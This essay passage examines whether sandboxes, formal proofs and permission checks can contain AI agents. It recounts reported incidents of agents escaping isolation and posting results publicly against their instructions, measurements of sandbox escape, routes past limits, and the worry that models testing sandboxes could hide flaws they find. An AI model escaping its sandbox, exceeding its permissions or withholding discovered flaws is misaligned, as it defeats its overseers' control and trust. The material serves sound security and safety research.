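
An agent, however, can use its harness to find information that was left out of its model's training data. Suppose a developer removes everything about computer break-ins from the training data of the model behind the contracts agent. If a supplier uses hidden text to tell the agent to break into the payroll server, an agent with web access can search for instructions, try them and learn from the error messages. To keep that knowledge from the agent, the company would have to filter everything the agent can read as carefully as the developer filtered the training data.

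Many harmful actions don't require special knowledge. An agent that mails contracts to a stranger or pays a fraudulent invoice uses the same knowledge as one that does its job properly. Removing that knowledge would leave the agent unable to send mail or pay bills.

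## Can it be proved that a limit will hold?

An agent needs much of the knowledge that could be used to do harm, so the limits on its actions have to hold. Most of the evidence about such limits comes from tests, which cover only the attacks that someone tried. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of. However, the proof applies to a description of the system, and the real system may differ from it.

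### A shield for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a limit that comes with a proof. A shield is a small program that sits between a learning system and whatever it controls, and removes any action that could lead to a forbidden state. In their example, a controller learns to run a hot-water tank with as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The designers know three things about it:

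- An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and a closed valve lets in none.
- Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.
- Once the valve has opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds, which limits wear.

Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the controller tries to open the valve. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and none flows out. The level reaches 99 litres after two seconds, but the valve has to stay open for another second, so the tank overflows. The shield therefore has to stop the valve from opening in the first place. The level must stay strictly below 100 litres, so even a starting level of 94 is too high, because 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. In whole litres, the shield keeps a closed valve closed whenever the level is above 93. Similarly, the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until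 the tank holds at least 4 litres.

Software computes these thresholds by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. The game for the tank has 602 states, each combining a water level with the valve's recent history. The software marks the states that break a rule, then marks every state from which the environment could force the game into a marked one, whatever the controller does. It repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to unmarked states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the controller can never break a rule, and that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary, given what the designers know.

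The proof holds however the controller learns and whatever its goal is, even if it was trained to flood the building. But the proof assumes that the tank behaves as the designers described, and the shield guarantees nothing once it doesn't. For example, if a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, a tank that held 93 litres could reach 102.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Software for isolating an agent has far too many states to list in this way, but people can still prove properties of it by reasoning through the code step by step. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that grants access through capabilities. It has about 10,000 lines of verified code, compared with tens of millions in Linux. Klein and colleagues (2009) first proved it correct. They wrote "we prove everything else" after listing the parts they assumed to work, such as the compiler and the hardware.

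The project has since extended the proofs. According to its page *seL4 Proofs*, they establish the following, though not for every processor and configuration:

- The C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing more.
- The machine code does what the C code describes, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.
- A program cannot change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without authorization.
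- The software that sets up the system gives each program the permissions that the developer specified.

The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is good evidence that the proofs work for the code they cover.

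seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where they do not apply. On ARM processors, the kernel includes about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) that the proofs assume to be correct. About 1,200 lines of start-up code are also outside the main proof. The hardware must work as the model describes, and devices that write directly to memory, such as many network cards, must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs cannot learn one another's secrets leaves out timing, a side channel that Sison (2026) and colleagues are still working to cover with help from new hardware features. The project says plainly that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

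A proof that the kernel enforces permissions correctly does not show that someone chose the right permissions. If the company ran its contracts agent on seL4, the kernel would stop the agent's programs from opening the payroll only if nobody had given them a capability for it.

### Proposals to rest AI safety on proof

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than a kernel. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. They would surround AI systems with precise rules about which actions can occur. Even a system that nobody understands could be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe.

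*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of such approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must or must not happen, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. For the tank, the flow rates belong to the world model, the rule against overflowing is part of the specification, and the game-solving software is the verifier. The world model only needs to describe what matters to the specification.

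Tegmark has also suggested proving properties of what a neural network has learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes software that extracted the method a small network had learned for adding numbers and converted it into ordinary code. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but argues from it that the law should forbid AGI without quantitative safety bounds.

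### Wrong specifications and missing physics

One objection is that the specification may be wrong. Suppose the company proves that its agent never mails a contract to a supplier. The agent could still mail a summary with every competitor's price in it without making the proof wrong. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, points out that checking a specification is hard for any software. He argues that checking one for an agent in the physical world would require a complete physical model to predict each action's consequences.

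No such model exists for most of the dangers people worry about. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the craft's software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

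Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A model that an AI system learns from data would not remove the problem. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of such models, that accurate predictions alone do not make a model safe to act on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the planning that uses the predictions.

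One reply to Dickson's post objects that the proposals include much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine rejects every sequence on a list doesn't require simulating a body, although biologists still have to write the list. Most limits on software agents don't require physical simulation either, because they concern exactly definable facts about data inside a computer, such as which account receives a payment or which file a program opens. The objection about physics, though strong against a proof that an AI system will never cause harm, is therefore much weaker against a proof that it cannot open the payroll file.

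### How much AI lowers the cost of proofs

Proofs have also required a lot of work. The seL4 project took about 20 person-years and produced more than 100,000 lines of proof. Jilk adds that every revision of an agent's software needs a new proof. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific criticisms but expected AI to become much better at mathematics.

Such proofs exist, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs about software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this better than specialized systems. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates the cost of proving a kernel like seL4 again with AI. The original project involved 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals, and one AI prover costs an average of $12.60 per benchmark problem, for a total of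 $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The paper calls this too expensive, but it comes to $45,000 to $90,000 for each of the 20 person-years the original proof took, which is probably less than a specialist costs. The estimate assumes that the AI could prove every goal at the average price, and that people have already designed the kernel for proof and finished its specification.

AI can write specifications too, but mistakes are hardest to notice there. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Claude models to write both the specification and the proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The proof treats the agent's model as a source of arbitrary actions and shows that, whatever the model outputs, the framework reads files only inside one folder, calls only the tools on an allowlist and stops after a fixed number of steps. Each full run of the process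 used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and the proof checker needed at most 2.5 seconds for each part.

In one test, however, the AI wrote a specification that checked nothing. Moon and Varshney had given it the program's code and a template for the safety rules that did not fit the program. The AI left one of the template's fields empty, so a rule about everything in that field was automatically true. In the same way, a rule that every file on a list must be inside the permitted folder is automatically true if the program never adds any files to the list. The specification passed all three of the team's quality checks, and the proof checker accepted the proof. AI has greatly weakened the objection that proofs take too much work, but someone still has to check that they prove the right thing.

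### Permission checks with proofs

Several permission checks for agents now come with machine-checked proofs. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built one that compares each tool call with a policy written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. A rule can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange. They proved that the software's decision always matches the mathematical meaning of the policy. The software refuses a call if any evidence is missing or malformed.

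On the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, unprotected agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while agents with LeanGuard made none. When LeanGuard told agents which rule a refused call had broken, they completed 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% without LeanGuard. The Lean policy covers only the part of the benchmark's written policy that a check on tools can enforce. A second model judged the agents against the whole written policy and found violations in 6.5% of conversations with LeanGuard and 9.7% without. That judge makes mistakes, but the remaining violations suggest how much a formal policy can leave out.

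A strict policy can still prevent agents from doing ordinary tasks, even if it is proved to hold. On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents only to read. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind project, applies proofs to agents that run shell commands. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report's file, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy gave the file a stricter label. Like Flowsh, it runs each command in a sandbox and holds back file changes and network requests until the policy allows them.

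The policy has 24 rules with many exceptions, so it could easily contain a gap. The team therefore stated seven properties that the policy should guarantee, and used an AI model to prove them in Lean for action sequences of any length. One property is that secret data never reaches an outside server. Another is that an agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

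In two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that used only operations it can track, and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. The team had refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it may stop more harmless work elsewhere. The proofs also rely on Tether's description of what a command did, such as "copied this file to that one". Sistla and colleagues tested the software that produces this description but did not prove it correct, and they trust the Linux kernel underneath it. Proofs about the flow of data cannot interpret content, for example to notice malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. The team estimates that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need such interpretation.

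*PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's stored memory, also lists the guarantees checked in Lean separately from those proved on paper. A buyer who hears that a product is "formally verified" needs such a list to know what the phrase covers.

Companies have started to use these methods in products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a permission check for agents that uses a policy language called Cedar. It analyses a whole set of policies for conflicts before they take effect. AWS also models each of Cedar's main components and uses Lean to prove properties of those models. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced formal verification for CEL, another policy language, because AI agents now write policies and may fit them too closely to the available tests.

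### The halting-problem argument

Some researchers argue that it is impossible to prove that a sufficiently intelligent system will stay contained. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) presents their best-known argument. It builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

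The argument derives a contradiction from the assumption that a perfect test for harm exists:

1. Suppose someone has written `Harm(R, D)`, a test that always finishes and correctly reports whether program `R` with input `D` will harm people.
2. Choose any program `T` and input `I`. `T` only computes and has no access to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, `HaltHarm(T, I)`. It runs `T` on `I` and, if `T` finishes, calls `HarmHumans()`, a function that harms people.
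4. `HaltHarm` therefore harms people if `T` finishes, and harms nobody if `T` runs forever.
5. Apply the test `Harm` to `HaltHarm` with the input `(T, I)`. If the answer is yes, `T` finishes. If the answer is no, `T` runs forever.
6. This procedure would solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible. The test `Harm` therefore can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act. Rice's theorem, a related result, extends the difficulty to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

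### What the argument leaves open

The proof is correct, but it concerns a test that must give the right answer for every program. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". People can still prove things about particular programs. For example, the contracts agent's short program for comparing three prices runs its loop three times, prints three numbers and stops, and a proof of this takes a few lines.

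A system can also run only programs that pass a stricter test. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a machine's actions when they would be harmful and allowing them otherwise. The requirement to allow every harmless action makes the task impossible. A checker that may refuse harmless programs only has to sort programs into "proved safe" and "not proved safe". Type checking is a light form of this, since Scala's compiler rejects some harmless programs to avoid accepting ones that break its rules.

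Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply this idea to agents. An agent must attach a proof to every tool call, and software called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is valid. In their illustration, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros of a family's money and may send a passport only to the consulate. If it tries to book a room for 900 euros, it must prove that the total stays within the budget whatever the hotel replies. If it follows a planted message and tries to send the passport to another address, it would have to prove a false statement, so it cannot find a valid proof. The Airlock writes each statement itself, so the agent cannot choose an easier one to prove.

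Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is quick. The agent searches for the proof, and the trusted base includes only the checker, the rest of the Airlock and the tool descriptions. If the agent cannot find a proof for a safe action, the action does not run, so the halting problem makes the system somewhat less useful but does not let a harmful call through. As with the other systems, the contract itself may be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the Airlock would enforce a badly written contract just as strictly.

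Removing the harmful function also avoids the problem. Step 3 requires a program that can call `HarmHumans()`. If an interpreter contains no such function and no way to reach one, nobody can write `HaltHarm` for it, and whether `T` finishes no longer matters. Step 2 already relies on this kind of limit, because it assumes that a program without access to the world is harmless. The shield and seL4 are similar, because their proofs cover what can get out of the system and leave the computation inside it unrestricted.

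Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligent machine must be free of such restrictions if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The theorem does not establish that a useful machine must be unrestricted, but their concern points to a real difficulty, because most harm does not come from a function that can be identified and blocked. A system that advises a government on an epidemic may only be able to write reports, but a report can be disastrously wrong, and nobody could remove that danger without stopping the system from writing them.

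### Haider's five limits

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider combines the halting-problem argument with four others. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI system does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Each argument shows that some form of control is impossible, but none rules out built-in limits.

| Claimed limit | Haider's argument | What it leaves open |
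|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | The order "Disobey this order" contradicts itself, much like the unprovable statements in Gödel's theorem, so explicit orders cannot give complete control. | A missing network connection is not an order, so no such contradiction arises. |
| Indeterminacy | No set of rules captures morality, for example when a self-driving car must endanger either its passengers or pedestrians. | A rule that payments may go only to approved accounts does not require a complete theory of morality. |
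| Incorrigibility | A system may ignore a command to shut down, or rewrite its own code, if obeying conflicts with its goal. | A limit outside the system does not need its cooperation, as long as the system cannot change the software that enforces the limit. |
| Unverifiability | By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so an AI system cannot prove that a more powerful successor is reliable. | A separate checker can verify each of the successor's actions without proving that its reasoning is sound. |
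| Incomputability | A perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. | People can prove particular programs safe and refuse to run the rest. |

The definition requires more than a limit has to provide. The designers of the water tank can't predict when the controller will open the valve, but they know it won't open it at 95 litres. Haider's practical advice is also milder than the title suggests. The paper recommends giving up on perfect control and managing the risk instead, with monitoring, human oversight and formal verification as an imperfect aid.

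Incorrigibility matters most in practice, because if a system's goal conflicts with a limit, breaking the limit may help it reach the goal. It could do so by exploiting an error in the parts the proofs don't cover, such as seL4's start-up code or the software that interprets commands for Tether.

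## Do built-in limits hold when the system can find flaws in them?

Most sandboxed software does only what a programmer wrote, so it attacks the sandbox only if somebody planned the attack beforehand. A language model can plan an attack itself. It can read code, try inputs, learn from error messages and continue for hours. It can start doing this without a hostile goal, just because its task would be easier to finish from outside the sandbox.

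### Routes past a limit

Suppose the contracts agent runs on a virtual machine whose only outside connection is to a server that supplies Python libraries. The agent could still get past its limits in several ways.

The isolation software may contain an error. It relies on a large amount of trusted code, and one mistake in the wrong place can be enough to break the isolation. Products made for AI agents have such mistakes too. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product. The flaw could let an agent send data outside the approved networks.

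A permitted connection may also allow more than its designer intended. The company connects the agent to the package server to provide libraries, but the agent can send any request the server accepts. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym's agent whose permission specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on.

Some permissions are harmful only in combination. Suppose the contracts agent is allowed to write summaries to a shared folder, and a second agent is allowed to read that folder and send mail. Neither can leak a contract alone, but the first can put a supplier's prices in a summary that the second mails out. Someone who reviews each agent's permissions separately will miss this. Reviewing combinations is slow, since 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

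In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) applies this to whole populations of agents. He points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If people's personal agents did the same through email and shared documents, they could spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, even if every sandbox worked as designed. Green adds that nobody has yet seen a self-replicating prompt injection in the wild, though OpenAI's researchers have evidence that models will pass one on.

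An agent may also be able to change its own limits. For this reason, ScopeGate takes no part of its policy from a model. The problem is easier to overlook at a company whose agents maintain its software, because the files they edit may include the sandbox's settings. An agent that gains administrator rights has similar control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines.

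### Persuading the people in charge

Even if the software behind a limit has no flaws, somebody can usually switch the limit off or grant an exception. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses this problem for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle is useful only if people read its answers, so it always has a way to influence them. It could try to talk them into releasing it, or give advice that serves its own goals. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous.

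In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, tested whether a confined AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in text conversations with volunteers who were sure they could keep it confined. The first two volunteers agreed to let it out, but Yudkowsky lost two of three later games. The conversations remain secret, and five games between people are weak evidence of how trained staff would respond to a real system.

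More recent evidence comes from security tests of real models. According to Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. An agent can often gain access without deceiving anyone, by asking for one more permission to finish its task. Claude Code's users approve nearly all such requests. If operators grant every tool a role might need, the agent doesn't have to ask.

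### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky also gave a general reason why built-in limits may fail, which he called the "nearest unblocked strategy". An optimiser searches for the plan that scores best on some measure. If its designers forbid that plan, it settles on the next best, which is often a slight variation that does the same harm but falls outside the wording of the ban.

Suppose someone asks the contracts agent to get its summary to a colleague, but the company has removed the mail tool. The agent might put the summary in a calendar invitation. If the company blocks invitations, the agent might paste the text into a comment on a public document. Each ban removes only one way of delivering the summary, so the agent can try another without any intent to leak information.

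*openai shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of an incident in which a model got around its sandbox. The model had found a faster way to train a small language model, and its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the public benchmark's instructions told participants to post on GitHub, and the model followed those. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and posted the result publicly. Earlier models were less persistent and had not found any flaws.

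Yudkowsky's argument applies most directly to blocklists. To get past an allowlist, the agent has to find an error in the software that enforces the list, or misuse something the list permits. A good enough search will probably find such a route if one exists, but the argument doesn't show that one does.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small chance of escape becomes a large one if an agent can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of getting past a limit, and that the attempts are independent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Each attempt has a 0.999 chance of failing, so the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The agent has about a 63% chance of getting past the limit at least once.

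Suppose the company adds a second layer, equally strong and independent of the first, and the agent has to get past both in the same attempt. Its chance of success falls to one in a million per attempt and about 0.1% over 1,000 attempts.

That improvement depends on the agent having to start again each time. If it can get past the first layer, stay there and spend its remaining attempts on the second, it needs only two successes at any point in the 1,000 attempts, which has a probability of about 26%. A company can prevent this by discarding the virtual machine after every attempt, as long as the agent has nowhere else to leave notes.

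The two layers may also share a part. If one attempt in 1,000 breaks the first layer, and one in ten of those also breaks the second through the shared part, then about one attempt in 10,000 breaks both.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| One layer | 63% |
| Two independent layers, with a fresh start for each attempt | 0.1% |
| Two independent layers, with progress kept between attempts | 26% |
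| Two layers with a fresh start each time, where a tenth of the breaks in the first also break the second | 9.5% |

Repeated attempts to get past a limit don't each have the same independent chance of success. If the software has no flaw that the agent can reach, every attempt will fail, which is why proofs like those for seL4 are valuable. If there is a flaw, an agent that learns from its failures becomes more likely to succeed as it keeps trying. Agents that share what they learn can do better still. OpenAI found that agents meant to work separately had shared discoveries and continued one another's work, so their progress accumulated across many tasks.

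### Layers that share parts

Two layers rarely fail independently. One error in the kernel can defeat both a container and a file restriction such as Landlock. If two virtual machines on different computers run the same hypervisor, a flaw found on one will work on the other. Layers can also share less visible parts, such as a sign-in service, an administrator's account or the script that configures them.

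Even layers with no code in common can have the same weakness if their designers made the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, but several of them failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. The designers of a sandbox and of the firewall around it might likewise both assume that nobody would use a package server to pass messages.

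One safeguard can interfere with another. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims the attack gets past the tool's automatic approval of commands about 80% of the time. In a few runs, the model detected that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier that checks commands blocked the attempt.

To get the full benefit of a second layer, a company would have to run it on different software and hardware, under different administrators, and discard the agent's working environment between attempts. Few companies will do all of this for an agent that compares contracts, but they can at least check which single error would defeat both layers in each pair.

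### What happened in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested whether limits hold against models that can look for flaws:

- In July, OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind smolagents, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed.
- In September, OpenAI's agents got out again, because the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.
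- In October, OpenAI reported that its strongest models had found further flaws in its strengthened isolation, and it says it has fixed them.
- In November, Anthropic reported that its recent models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, and that simple measures reduced this by up to 96%.

The November figures come from *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and places something useful outside it. It therefore measures how often a model escapes through an existing weakness, and provides little evidence about whether the model could break a sound sandbox. The models also ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

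Reaching outside is not always serious. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives separate figures for cases where a model used outside resources without reasonable authorization. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models. Anthropic isn't sure why the newest models improved.

The measure behind the 96% was text in the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that described the sandbox and its rules, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission. With this text, the newest models reached outside the sandbox in at most about 2% of cases. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on each command before it runs. With all three in place, five of the six models never misused outside resources, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of cases.

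The instruction worked well in Siren partly because the models faced only a temptation, with no competing prompt injection. At a rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of 35 runs reaches outside a sandbox with openings as easy as Siren's would be slightly above 50%. According to 杨, Anthropic says such measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws.

### Was it ordinary engineering failure?

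*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two opposing views of these incidents. Security practitioners mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment, meaning that the models' goals did not match what their developers wanted, and expect worse incidents as models get better at hiding their reasoning.

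The security practitioners' view has a good case behind it. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way with the right tools, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. In The Stack's *openai predicted hugging face attack*, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI says one of the connections available to OpenAI's isolated agents was "entirely unnecessary".

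The company also missed warnings. An internal team noticed unusual agent activity in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Green adds that they rebuilt the affected server without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

Anthropic's incidents involved even less skill at escaping. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic found no example of a model breaking out of its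 sandbox software to reach outside resources during an evaluation. Models did use various configuration mistakes, but they did not compromise any system outside the sandbox.

Better engineering may not cure the problem. The models in OpenAI's October tests attacked isolation that the company had just strengthened at great expense. Kitson reports that OpenAI responded with patches for the Linux kernel, Docker, gVisor and Kata Containers. Careful companies rely on this software, so negligence does not explain the flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested a model made for security work. The firm concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer contain an agent skilled at finding flaws, because the machine includes too much code that the agent can attack.

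Configuration mistakes will also continue. Kitson attributes the September escape to a wrongly configured server, two months after OpenAI had made isolation a priority. Every large organisation makes such mistakes, and many of the mistakes do no harm because nobody looks for them. If thousands of agents have a reason to look for them, the same rate of mistakes leads to many more escapes.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two camps. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that more work on controlling agents from outside would do more good than the same amount of work on alignment. But they don't consider control solved, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

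Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that the models in the July incident never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. Because their weights stayed there, somebody could have found the machines and switched them off as a last resort.

### Limiting options or shaping motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "option control", which restricts what an AI system is able to bring about, from "motivation control", which shapes what it wants. A system's options depend on its environment and its abilities, so a sandbox and a filter on training data are both forms of option control. Carlsmith applies the distinction to the danger that an AI system far more capable than people might take control of the world. If such a system had no option with a real chance of success, preventing a takeover would not depend on its motives, though they would still affect whether it did useful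 work.

Option control has an advantage over relying on a system's motives because, if it works, the system never gets a real chance to take over. Developers who rely on motives can't safely rehearse that situation, which is the one that matters most, so the motives have to carry over to it correctly the first time.

But limits on options have to cover plans that people might never think of, or might not recognise until too late. Carlsmith also gives an example of how little occasional checking achieves. If a system needs five bad actions to copy itself to outside computers, and reviewers check one action in every thousand, the chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. Reviewers who check more may still respond too slowly, as when OpenAI took weeks to understand what one of its teams had noticed in May.

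For these reasons, Carlsmith doubts that people with only fairly weak AI helpers could contain such a system by restricting its options. But he thinks researchers have given restrictions too little attention for systems around human level or somewhat above it. Isolation may therefore be a sensible main safeguard for today's contracts agent but a poor one for a system that understands the isolation software better than its designers do. Nobody knows exactly where between these two isolation stops being enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already lists sandboxing as one of several safeguards, along with alignment, monitoring and software that blocks harmful use.

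In a single run, the chance of escape is the chance that the agent tries to escape multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an agent tries in 2% of its runs and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it escapes once in 50,000 runs on average. Work on the agent's motives reduces the first chance, and work on isolation reduces the second. Training that makes a model more persistent raises both chances.

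Impossible tasks seem to make this problem worse. OpenAI's July evaluation had 898 tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. A developer can, with little effort, reduce an agent's incentive to break out of a sandbox by letting it report that it can't finish and by not rewarding it for getting the answer some other way.

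### Defence with the same models

A model that can find flaws in a sandbox can also help the people who maintain the sandbox find them. OpenAI argued after the July incident that such models should help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, work out how the weaknesses could combine, and repair them quickly. It has since written that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Hugging Face had used its own open models to contain the July intrusion and reconstruct what happened. Anthropic now has unreleased models attack its virtual machines so that its staff can repair the flaws the models find.

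Defenders have advantages. They can use a new model before anyone else, give it the source code, and have it attack a copy of the system, where a successful attack does no harm. They can also run a long search. Kitson reports that OpenAI's October tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. The resulting patches to open-source software can protect everyone who installs them, including companies that could not pay for such a search.

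A defender can also change the system being attacked by removing unneeded code, closing connections, or replacing a component with a smaller one that has been proven correct. Each repair leaves fewer flaws to find in a small program that seldom changes, but a large system that gets new features every week may gain flaws as fast as anyone repairs them.

Attackers have an advantage because one flaw may be enough. Suppose a sandbox has 20 serious flaws and the defender's model finds 18. If a later model has an even chance of finding each of the remaining two, it has a 75% chance of finding at least one. Repairs also help only once people install them, and the flaw that Green mentions had been public for weeks. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but acknowledges that future models may discover weaknesses it doesn't know about. Kapoor and Narayanan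 think better agents might shift the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, but that nobody can be certain yet.

A developer should therefore test a sandbox with a model at least as good at finding flaws as the one it will hold. If the sandbox will hold the most capable model in the world, the only candidate is that model itself. This works if the model reports every flaw it finds. Carlsmith warns that AI systems used to search for weaknesses might deliberately leave some out, particularly if they are working together. The developer would have no stronger model to check their work, so the strength of the sandbox would depend partly on the motives of the system inside it.
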